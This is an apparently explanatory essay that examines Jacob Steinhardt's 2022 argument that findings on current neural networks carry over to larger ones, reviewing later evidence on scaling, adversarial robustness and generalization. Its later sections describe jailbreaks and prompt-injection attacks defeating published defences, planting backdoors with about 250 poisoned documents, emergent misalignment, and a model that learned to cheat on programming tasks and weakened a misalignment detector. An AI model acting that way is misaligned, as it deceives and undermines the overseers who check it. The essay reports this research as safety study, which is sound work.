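# Jacob Steinhardt's "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far" and the case for safety research on present-day AI

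## What does the post argue, and how can it be true if larger systems behave differently?

"Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far" is a February 2022 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He argues that experiments on today's neural networks can uncover facts that stay true of much more capable ones, so people who want future AI to be safe have good reason to run such experiments now. Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* page, co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

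In the post, Steinhardt defends the last of four theses in his series *More Is Different for AI*, which ran in January and February 2022. He begins the series by describing a split among people who worry about AI risk. Those who take what he calls the Engineering view start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to grow. Those who take the Philosophy view start with very advanced systems and reason from thought experiments about things no current system could do, such as Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories.

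Both camps think that systems with the wrong objectives are a problem. Engineers cite cases like Facebook's recommender system, while the Philosophy camp relies on conceptual arguments and is more confident that the problem is big, perhaps enough to threaten humanity's existence. They disagree more about robustness. Engineers consider a self-driving car's failure on an unusual road a central safety problem. Someone in the Philosophy camp may expect more data to fix the car, and worries about tasks for which humans could not provide the right data even in principle.

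Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side, but in his first posts he tried to move engineers toward the Philosophy view. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he argued that scaling up keeps producing behaviour nobody planned. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he recommended using thought experiments alongside current systems and comparisons with humans. In February, he returned to the Engineering side with *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, which explains what he calls his biggest disagreement with the Philosophy view, that he thinks it underrates data.

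### Two cases of emergence

The series takes its title from *More Is Different*, in which the physicist Anderson (1972) argued that nobody can understand large aggregates of particles by simply extrapolating from a few, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for emergence in which the change is sharp. The nuclear reaction that starts when enough uranium is packed densely together is a phase transition, whereas job specialization emerges gradually as human populations grow.

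Steinhardt's best-known case from machine learning is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In few-shot learning, a model does a new task after seeing a handful of examples, here placed in the prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 was trained to predict text rather than to translate, and 93% of that text was English by word count, but its larger versions could translate after reading up to 64 sample translations. Steinhardt measures this in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human reference translations. He reads the curve as rising from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

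The detailed results partly support this. Between the two smallest models, the score rises from 1.25 to 20.7 for Romanian to English and from 3.4 to 12.3 for English to German. But GPT-3's developers describe the same results as a "smooth trend of improvement", which is fair after that first jump: the Romanian to English score gains another 19 points across all the remaining sizes, up to 175 billion parameters. Translation is therefore a clearer example of emergence than of a phase transition, since the only sharp rise is between two small models. Arithmetic looks more abrupt, with a jump between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and only the larger one is reliable at two-digit sums. But those sizes differ by more than a factor of 13, and no model in between was tested.

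In grokking, the other case, training gets longer but the model stays the same size. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to fill in arithmetic tables such as division modulo 97. They showed it half the entries and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 training steps, the network was right on almost every entry it had trained on. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the unseen entries until about 100,000 steps, so anyone who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized. Its accuracy on the unseen entries caught up only near a million steps.

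A year later Steinhardt co-wrote a study of what happens inside such a network during the wait. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took addition modulo 113 and recovered the algorithm that their network had learned:

- The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle.
- It combines the rotations for *a* and *b* into a single rotation for *a* + *b*.
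- For every candidate answer *c* it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine peaks when *c* is the correct answer.
- It does this at five frequencies at once and adds up the results, so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

When the researchers deleted the key frequencies, performance fell to chance. Deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

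Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. It had grown steadily throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, while weight decay (a constant pressure toward smaller weights) was removing the memorized answers.

In this case, at least, the score jumped while the mechanism built up gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form in a short proposition. If an ability *s*(*C*) improves smoothly with scale *C*, and a benchmark reports 1 when *s*(*C*) has reached a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, the reported result jumps even though the ability does not. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find regularities that continue through a phase transition. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers typically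 derive measures of hidden progress from the finished network and only then apply them to earlier stages of training, so someone watching the run live would not have known which frequencies to look at.

### A finding is not a trend line

In January, Steinhardt concluded from such cases that pure trend extrapolation is "self-defeating" as a tool for predicting the future, because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He listed four breaks: cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, cheap computing power did the same for deep networks around 2015, and few-shot learning and grokking followed in 2020 and 2021. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, and he admits in a footnote that selection and recency probably bias the list. But breaks are a concern even if they are not becoming more frequent. Nanda and colleagues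 cite work by Pan and colleagues in which as little as 30% more parameters could lead to reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its score instead of doing the intended task.

A few weeks later, Steinhardt writes that empirical findings often generalize very far, even across phase transitions. He grants that this seems to contradict his earlier argument.

Steinhardt's answer is that a finding can hold even when a trend breaks. A trend forecast assumes that a curve will continue. A finding is a regularity, such as "more pretraining reduces the labelled data needed", and it can stay true when such curves change shape. Steinhardt does not use grokking to make this point, but it is a good example. Extending the test-accuracy curve from step 50,000 would predict that the network never generalizes, missing the later jump. But Power and colleagues also found that networks with less training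 data take longer to generalize, and the jump doesn't contradict this finding, which concerns when the jump happens. On one task, with a quarter to a third of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

Steinhardt attaches the condition that one has to think about which generalization is right and what might stop it from holding. Grokking again shows why this matters. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without regularization, meaning some pressure toward simpler solutions, such as weight decay. Power and colleagues also trained tiny transformers on modular arithmetic, but got their most dramatic run with no weight decay. So even between two such similar setups, it doesn't hold that grokking requires weight decay. Perhaps the right generalization is that grokking requires some pressure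 toward simpler solutions, which could be just a side effect of the optimizer. Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal along those lines.

Larger systems can behave differently while obeying the same laws. In Anderson's essay, an ammonia molecule turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second and a sugar molecule never does, although the same quantum mechanics governs both. Steinhardt still doesn't base his case on physics, because physical laws have fundamental symmetries that nobody should expect in machine learning. He needs findings that held up after some emergent change in the systems under study.

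The post also does not mention scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. Steinhardt uses a different kind of evidence for his claim about what persists as networks grow, though scaling laws might seem to support it.

### The argument step by step

The post does not number its premises. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Growth in scale sometimes changes what neural networks do in kind, so current trends alone are a poor guide to later systems.
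2. Adversarial examples (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong) have affected every kind of network Steinhardt knows of since their discovery in 2013.
3. More and better pretraining has kept reducing the labelled data a network needs, all the way down to few-shot learning.
4. On out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike its training data, a network that is good at its task will choose from a fairly small set of plausible behaviours.
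5. In biology, the phage group studied viruses that attack bacteria, and much of what it found holds for humans too.
6. Regularities of this sort persist because some mechanism makes them persist, though people often recognize the mechanism only in hindsight.
7. Therefore well-chosen experiments on current systems can tell us a lot about future systems, and safety researchers can build on the results.

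This argument is inductive, and it rests on few examples from machine learning. Steinhardt labels the claim about out-of-distribution inputs a prediction, so adversarial examples and data efficiency are the only findings he shows to have generalized already. He chose them because they had held up, and he does not say how many other findings did not. He also concedes that findings in machine learning have not yet had many orders of magnitude to generalize across, so he adds examples from biology, where organisms range from one cell in a bacterium to 30 trillion in a human.

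The series' *Appendix* discusses why biology is a better comparison for machine learning than a field such as economics, where results notoriously fail to transfer from one setting to another. Steinhardt guesses that rapid controlled experiments reveal lawlike behaviour. Economists can rarely run them, biologists can, and machine-learning researchers can run them more easily than either. He adds that he could be wrong, and proposes testing the idea by seeing whether the science of machine learning uncovers important, robust phenomena within five years (by early 2027) and whether these survive repeated phase transitions.

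Another objection is that the experiments were unnecessary because their lessons were obvious beforehand, such as the lesson that any plan for safe AI must cope with adversarial examples. Steinhardt replies that the papers introducing such ideas have thousands of citations each, so anyone who finds them obvious in advance could instantly become one of the field's most successful researchers. This reply is a little hasty, since a result can be both heavily cited and guessable. The point about mechanisms is a stronger answer, because a regularity looks inevitable once somebody has explained it. In the phage group's day, some biologists doubted that anything as simple as a virus could teach them much.

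Steinhardt concludes only that findings from well-chosen experiments "often" carry over to larger systems. He also says that safety is not easy and that conceptual arguments will be necessary alongside empirical work.

### Weights and hours

Steinhardt's position is moderate. In another post in the series, he assigns weights to the "anchors", or reference classes, that he uses to think about future AI. Current machine learning gets 4, complex systems such as brains, economies and ecosystems get 3, and thought experiments get 2. The other anchors, which include evolution and non-human animals, get 0.5 or less. He thinks the reverse ratio between current machine learning and thought experiments would also be defensible, but he rejects a ratio of 5:1 or more in either direction. The January posts argue against favouring current systems that heavily, and the February post argues against doing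 the same for thought experiments.

One commenter objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, because future systems will presumably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specifics are better but defended the numbers as a quick way to bring out implicit disagreements. "Biological systems" gets a weight of only 0.2, although biology supplies the longest-range evidence in the February post. A reader may well feel some tension there, but the weights concern what future AI will be like, while the phage group illustrates how far research on simple systems can reach.

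Steinhardt writes that empirical trends give a problem structure, which often takes it from "intractable" to "only 300,000 hours of work". In a footnote, he assumes that a typical research group has the equivalent of 7.5 full-time researchers, each working 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 15,000 hours. Four such groups would work 300,000 hours in five years, or 150 researcher-years.

Just before this, Steinhardt puts the work on the concerns the post discusses at "perhaps tens of thousands of researcher-hours", which is between 3 and 30 times smaller. The larger figure may describe hard problems in general and the smaller one only the concerns at hand, but Steinhardt does not say. He does not derive either number from an account of the tasks involved, and the footnote only converts hours into people and years.

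## Have the findings about robustness and data held up since 2022?

Steinhardt posted the appendix with his five-year test on 8 February 2022, so the test period ends in February 2027. As of December 2026, both of his findings about neural networks still hold. Researchers keep finding adversarial examples in new kinds of model, and pretrained models still learn from very few examples. Researchers have also found at least one new regularity. It is harder to say whether any of these regularities has survived the "repeated phase transitions" that the test requires.

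Steinhardt counted pretraining and few-shot learning as qualitative changes. Since 2022, developers have added models that reason at length before they answer and agents that use software tools. Abilities have also grown quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It seems reasonable to count these changes, even though emergence in Steinhardt's sense comes from an increase in scale and developers also changed their training methods. A safety researcher wants to know whether findings survive when systems start to behave differently, and it matters little whether more data or a new training method caused the new behaviour.

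It is also unclear whether the test counts only new phenomena. Steinhardt asks whether the field "uncovers" robust phenomena, which suggests new ones, so adversarial examples might not count because they were already nine years old when he wrote. In a footnote, he says he would also count discoveries made by interpretability researchers or by engineers trying to build better systems.

### Adversarial examples in language models and agents

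Steinhardt claimed that every network has adversarial examples and that adversarial training is the main partial remedy in every architecture and domain. In this method, developers attack their own model, collect the inputs it gets wrong, and train it on those inputs paired with the right answers.

The best-known early adversarial examples were images with changes too small to see. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are close equivalents for language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider gets a model to act against its user's wishes, for example by leaking private files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances of the problem that researchers had already studied for a decade.

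A cleverly worded request is hardly an imperceptible change, so this arguably stretches the idea, but a narrower version holds for language models too. For the 2024 paper *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, trained language models on simple sorting tasks such as telling spam from other email. When the researchers changed the texts without changing the right answer, the models often misclassified the altered texts.

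Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

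| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

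These rates apply to a determined attacker with a large budget, and ordinary users would see far fewer failures. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each one and did not use the same benchmark for all of them.

Algorithms that need little compute find adversarial examples for image models far better than any person can, but people are still better at finding them for language models. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Someone who generalized from image models in 2022 would have been right that language models could be fooled, but might well have been wrong to expect that a program using little compute could measure how badly.

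Commercial systems have the same weakness, though some have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Its testers went from needing minutes to find one to needing several hours over multiple generations of models, Computer Weekly reported.

By July 2026, some companies' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold. The testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000.

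That is good news for safety, and it is consistent with Steinhardt's claim that every network has adversarial examples. His claim holds if even one altered input makes a network give a wrong answer, while a universal jailbreak has to work on many different requests. A model could be very hard to jailbreak universally and still have many adversarial examples.

### Is adversarial training still the main remedy?

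The FAR.AI experiments from 2024 support Steinhardt here, and they also show the limits of scale. Without adversarial training, larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences, such as the random seed or the exact point in pretraining when the researchers took the model, could outweigh a doubling in size and sometimes even a tenfold increase.

Model size helped much more when the models were adversarially trained. The researchers trained models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters, starting with 2,000 clean examples and adding 200 attacked ones each round. They then tested the models on film reviews with a stronger version of the attack used in training. After ten rounds, the attack still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models. The larger models reached that level after only three rounds, and after ten the attack succeeded less than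 20% of the time. The larger models also gained some protection against a different kind of attack. But each round takes more computation for a larger model, so the advantage might shrink if every model were given the same amount.

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 relied on training against attacks, including MetaSecAlign, which had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this with image models, where training against weak or precomputed attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating fresh, strong attacks throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. This is fairly good evidence for Steinhardt's view, because work on image classifiers gave researchers a reason to distrust these defences for language models years before anyone built them.

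Developers now also use filters, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs. Filters are usually neural networks too, so they have adversarial examples of their own. The four in the table all failed most of the time, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The leading companies put more work into their filters. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes working with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters of this kind, and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In both cases the testers found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. If the fix includes training the filter on the new attacks, this is adversarial training applied to a different network, with people supplying the attacks. Filters probably now provide some of the protection that Steinhardt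 expected from adversarial training of the main model, but it is unclear how much, because the rising difficulty of jailbreaks reflects all of a company's safeguards at once.

There is less evidence on whether longer reasoning improves robustness. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor filter with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it, a model that reasons before it answers, and their attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. But they did not vary the amount of reasoning, and more of it might have helped.

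### Learning from very few examples

Steinhardt's other finding, that pretraining reduces the amount of labelled data a model needs, is easy to explain. A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its labelled examples, including which features of an email are worth noticing. A pretrained model learns most of this from unlabelled text. Once it has learned to predict the next word in billions of sentences, it already represents things like topic and tone, so it needs labels only to learn which of these matter for the task.

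Pretraining could greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs. Suppose it leaves 1,000 plausible rules for what counts as spam. Each yes-or-no label can at best rule out half of the remaining rules, so ten well-chosen labels could be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real training is less efficient, but Steinhardt has this sort of limit in mind when he bets that the trend will continue until a model needs only a handful of examples. He expects the trend to hold even after models gain a new ability such as good long-term planning.

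*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how many corrupted training examples it takes to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase.

In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and corrupted examples, which paired a harmful request containing a trigger phrase with a compliant answer. They varied the amount of harmless data and the number of corrupted examples separately, and reported the median of five runs for each combination. The number of corrupted examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and adding harmless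 data made very little difference. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the change.

### A fixed number of corrupted documents

In that study's main experiment, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

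A hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well across sizes, even though the documents' share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Large models would then seem safe, because nobody could plant that many documents. The assumption was wrong by a factor of about 600, which researchers discovered only by varying both model size and the amount of data. This illustrates Steinhardt's point that one has to think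 about which generalization is right.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues mention, which could partly explain why the extra clean data doesn't weaken the effect of the corrupted documents. It can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean data made little difference even between models of the same size. Dilution may have little effect in this range.

The result is a new regularity of the kind that meets Steinhardt's test, and it was found within his five years. It is also unwelcome, because the data efficiency that should make it easier to teach a model good behaviour also makes it easier to plant bad behaviour. It has not yet been shown to hold through a phase transition. The largest model in the study is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English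 to German, also depended on the number of corrupted examples, but it slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean data. The results therefore don't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtle behaviour in a much larger model and keep it there through the later stages of training.

### Scaling laws

Steinhardt's post doesn't discuss scaling laws, but they are a useful test of his distinction between a finding and a trend line. A simple scaling law has the form *L* = *aN*^(−*α*), where *L* is the model's error, *N* is its number of parameters, and *a* and *α* are constants fitted to experiments. Each doubling of *N* therefore reduces the error by the same percentage.

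Such laws also help developers decide how to spend a computing budget *C*. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best number of parameters, *N*, grows roughly as *C*^0.73. In 2022, a team at DeepMind redid the calculation for its Chinchilla model and got an exponent near 0.5. The newer exponent follows from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so with 20*N* tokens, *C* is proportional to *N*², and *N* grows as the square root of *C*.

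Under the 2020 rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model about 29 times larger on about 3.5 times as much data. Under the 2022 rule, model size and data should each grow 10-fold. With 10,000 times the computing power, the model should be about 830 times larger under the 2020 rule and 100 times larger under the 2022 rule. The power-law form held up, but the exponent changed enough that anyone who had extended the 2020 rule would have built models much too large for their training data.

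The power-law form has held up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that within a family of architectures the final error follows a predictable power law in computing power, data and model size. But it adds that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. Developers have to measure them, and the measurements can be wrong, as the change from 0.73 to 0.5 shows.

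Simon and colleagues also describe a regularity that researchers have explained. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, repeatedly steps downhill on a surface that represents the network's error. Let *η* be the step size and *λ* the surface's greatest curvature. On a simple bowl-shaped surface, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηλ*. If *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training should diverge.

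In real networks, the curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and then stays there. Researchers found this in several architectures in 2021. Later work showed that the curvature levels off because the overshooting pushes the network toward flatter parts of the surface. As Steinhardt would expect, the mechanism became clear only after the finding. However, the pattern is clearest when every step uses the full training set, and developers of large models use small batches instead.

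Scaling laws and the curvature pattern are probably the field's best candidates for lawlike behaviour, but researchers had discovered both before February 2022. On a strict reading of the five-year test, only the later explanations and corrections count as new. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a future theory but concede that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

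For safety, the bigger limitation is that scaling laws predict average error, while people care about particular behaviours. The FAR.AI researchers looked for a comparable formula for robustness and found none, even after adversarial training, although larger models did better almost throughout. They also mention that larger models more often gave wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Simon and colleagues note that the quantities that follow laws most closely are typically averages or totals over many weights and examples. A backdoor triggered by a single phrase hardly affects such an average, so a developer could fit an excellent scaling law to a family of models that all contain one.

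## Do neural networks generalize naturally enough to make alignment easier?

Steinhardt's boldest claim is about how neural networks behave on out-of-distribution inputs, where the training data do not determine what a network should do. On a scale from 0 (completely random behaviour) to 10 (exactly the intended behaviour), he puts them at about 8. He admits this prediction is fuzzier than his claims about adversarial examples and data efficiency.

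He attaches two conditions to this: the training data must be reasonably diverse, and the network must be accurate on inputs like those in its training data, which for a yes-or-no task means roughly 97% accuracy or higher. The network may still get new inputs wrong, but he expects its mistakes to be sensible. For instance, French street signs might confuse a model that had seen only American images, but he thinks it would mostly either ignore the text or take the sign for a similar-looking American one. He also expects even fairly weak signals about the right behaviour in a new situation to push a network toward that behaviour.

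The rating of 8 combines three things that can vary separately: how many generalizations are plausible, how easily a network can be moved from one to another, and how often it reaches the intended one. A network that is easy to move makes alignment easier only if people move it toward the intended generalization.

### Why a few bits might be enough

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, so a system might learn to fool the raters instead of doing what they want. Steinhardt believes that "do what humans actually want" belongs to a fairly simple space of natural generalizations, and that picking it out takes little extra information. He thinks preventing deception would be close to hopeless if "fool people" and "do what they want" were just two of limitless possible behaviours.

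As with the spam rules, ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits, could single out one of 1,024 equally likely generalizations, and about 20 bits could single out one of a million. If the candidates aren't equally likely, singling out one with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a one-in-a-billion candidate takes only about 30.

So the size of the space of candidates matters less than whether anyone can ask a question that separates the right candidate from the wrong ones. Suppose only two are left, "do what people want" and "do what makes people approve". When the raters judge correctly, both lead to the same output, so the ratings give no information about which one the network has learned. When the raters are mistaken, their ratings favour "do what makes people approve", which is the wrong candidate.

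Steinhardt accepts that direct supervision of outputs cannot provide these bits, citing deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. But he thinks there is a good chance that interpretability tools could provide them. The tools would have to be better than those of 2022, but he considers them within reach.

### Emergent misalignment

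In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a striking case of unintended generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the study, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Asked for philosophical reflections, it gave answers such as that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. (The name does not refer to emergence in Steinhardt's sense, since nothing grew in scale.)

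OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and added controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

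Wang and colleagues explain this with personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious or sarcastic. A model that acts like one of these characters is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character's influence, including its other traits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. When they added this feature to the original GPT-4o's internal activity, the model became misaligned, and when they subtracted it from the misaligned models' activity, misalignment fell.

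This is decent evidence that the set of plausible generalizations is small. The models began to act something like a stock villain, much as Steinhardt's image model would fall back on American signs. But this was the wrong generalization, because the models could have fitted the data better by writing bad code when asked for code and otherwise behaving as before.

That narrower solution may be hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach a different solution. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall and fitted the training data about as well. They searched on only one task, so such a solution could still exist.

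Steinhardt could reply that these experiments do not meet his conditions. A few thousand coding tasks are not diverse, and 80% is well short of 97%. Even on questions chosen to bring out misalignment, around four in five answers were not misaligned. More realistic data also did less harm. When Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary GPT-4o on flawed answers and code written by people, they found less than 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. These are good points, but developers fine-tune models on narrow data, so a rule that excludes such data leaves out cases that matter for safety.

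### Different bad advice, similar changes inside

If there are only a few natural ways to go wrong, models trained on different bad advice should change in similar ways internally. Soligo and colleagues found such a similarity in 2025. They calculated the average difference between one misaligned model's internal activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones. Removing the direction of that difference from other misaligned models' activity made them better aligned too.

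In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy, the components that move information between words, by how far transplanting each head into the original model pushed it toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. If the top fives had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be roughly one in a thousand.

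They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, and compared this with replacing the outputs of five random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

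The effect is large for finance and sports and weaker for medicine. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies came from the same original model, and Haseeb and Tahir used the medical copy's answers to locate the misaligned direction in every copy, which may explain some of the overlap. Still, the result fits Steinhardt's picture of a low-dimensional space better than the idea that each dataset damages the model in its own way.

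### Weak signals, in both directions

It takes surprisingly little to push a model into this villainous character. Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers was enough to cause broad misalignment. They conclude that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

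The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code on secure code, for 35 steps of four examples each, removed practically all of the measured misalignment. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left only 0.5%. This is very direct confirmation of Steinhardt's view that weak signals can determine which way a model generalizes. But a careless developer, or someone who tampers with the data, can also change how a model generalizes by supplying such signals.

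Feedback can also appear to work while teaching a model a generalization that nobody wanted. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, one such model produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Anthropic then tried to fix the problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the model behaved well only in chats and remained misaligned when programming. Behaving well in conversation was one of the generalizations that fit the feedback, so this is a small, real example of Steinhardt's point that approving a model's outputs may not determine what it has learned.

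Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that a model can learn how to do a bad thing without becoming the kind of character that does it, as long as training keeps the two sufficiently distinct. Permission could keep them distinct, because cheating that is allowed is no longer evidence of a bad character. In a post on the method, Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues in which inoculation prompting prevented emergent misalignment, so a line or two of text can change what a model learns from the same behaviour. Anthropic also warns that good prompts may be hard to pick in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

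Much larger signals can fail, though. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on three models about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, about fictional AIs that choose to behave well. The second was trained on as many documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

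On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour first. In more realistic chats, the difference mostly disappeared. On every chat test, the models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the third model, which was trained on neither. The one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored highest on a benchmark about concern for people's well-being. On agent tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

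Oddly, 140 examples of secure code could realign a model, while 340 million tokens of stories barely changed one. One possible reason is that the code examples trained the model's own behaviour, while the stories only described what other AIs did. The code also came last, whereas the stories were followed by a long stretch of other training. OpenAI adds that there may have been too little data, and suggests that both kinds of story may have helped by making alignment more salient. In any case, the effect of training data depends on more than its amount, so someone hoping to supply ten well-chosen bits would need to know which ten a network will respond to.

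In Steinhardt's favour, alignment improved on all but one of the same experiment's chat tests during reinforcement learning, although that training rewarded only correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Models sometimes drift toward the intended behaviour without anyone aiming for it, but they also drift away from it, as the models that learned to cheat did. The evidence therefore supports the claims that models have a small set of possible generalizations and are fairly sensitive to weak signals better than it supports an 8 out of 10 for reaching the right generalization.

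### Can interpretability provide the missing information?

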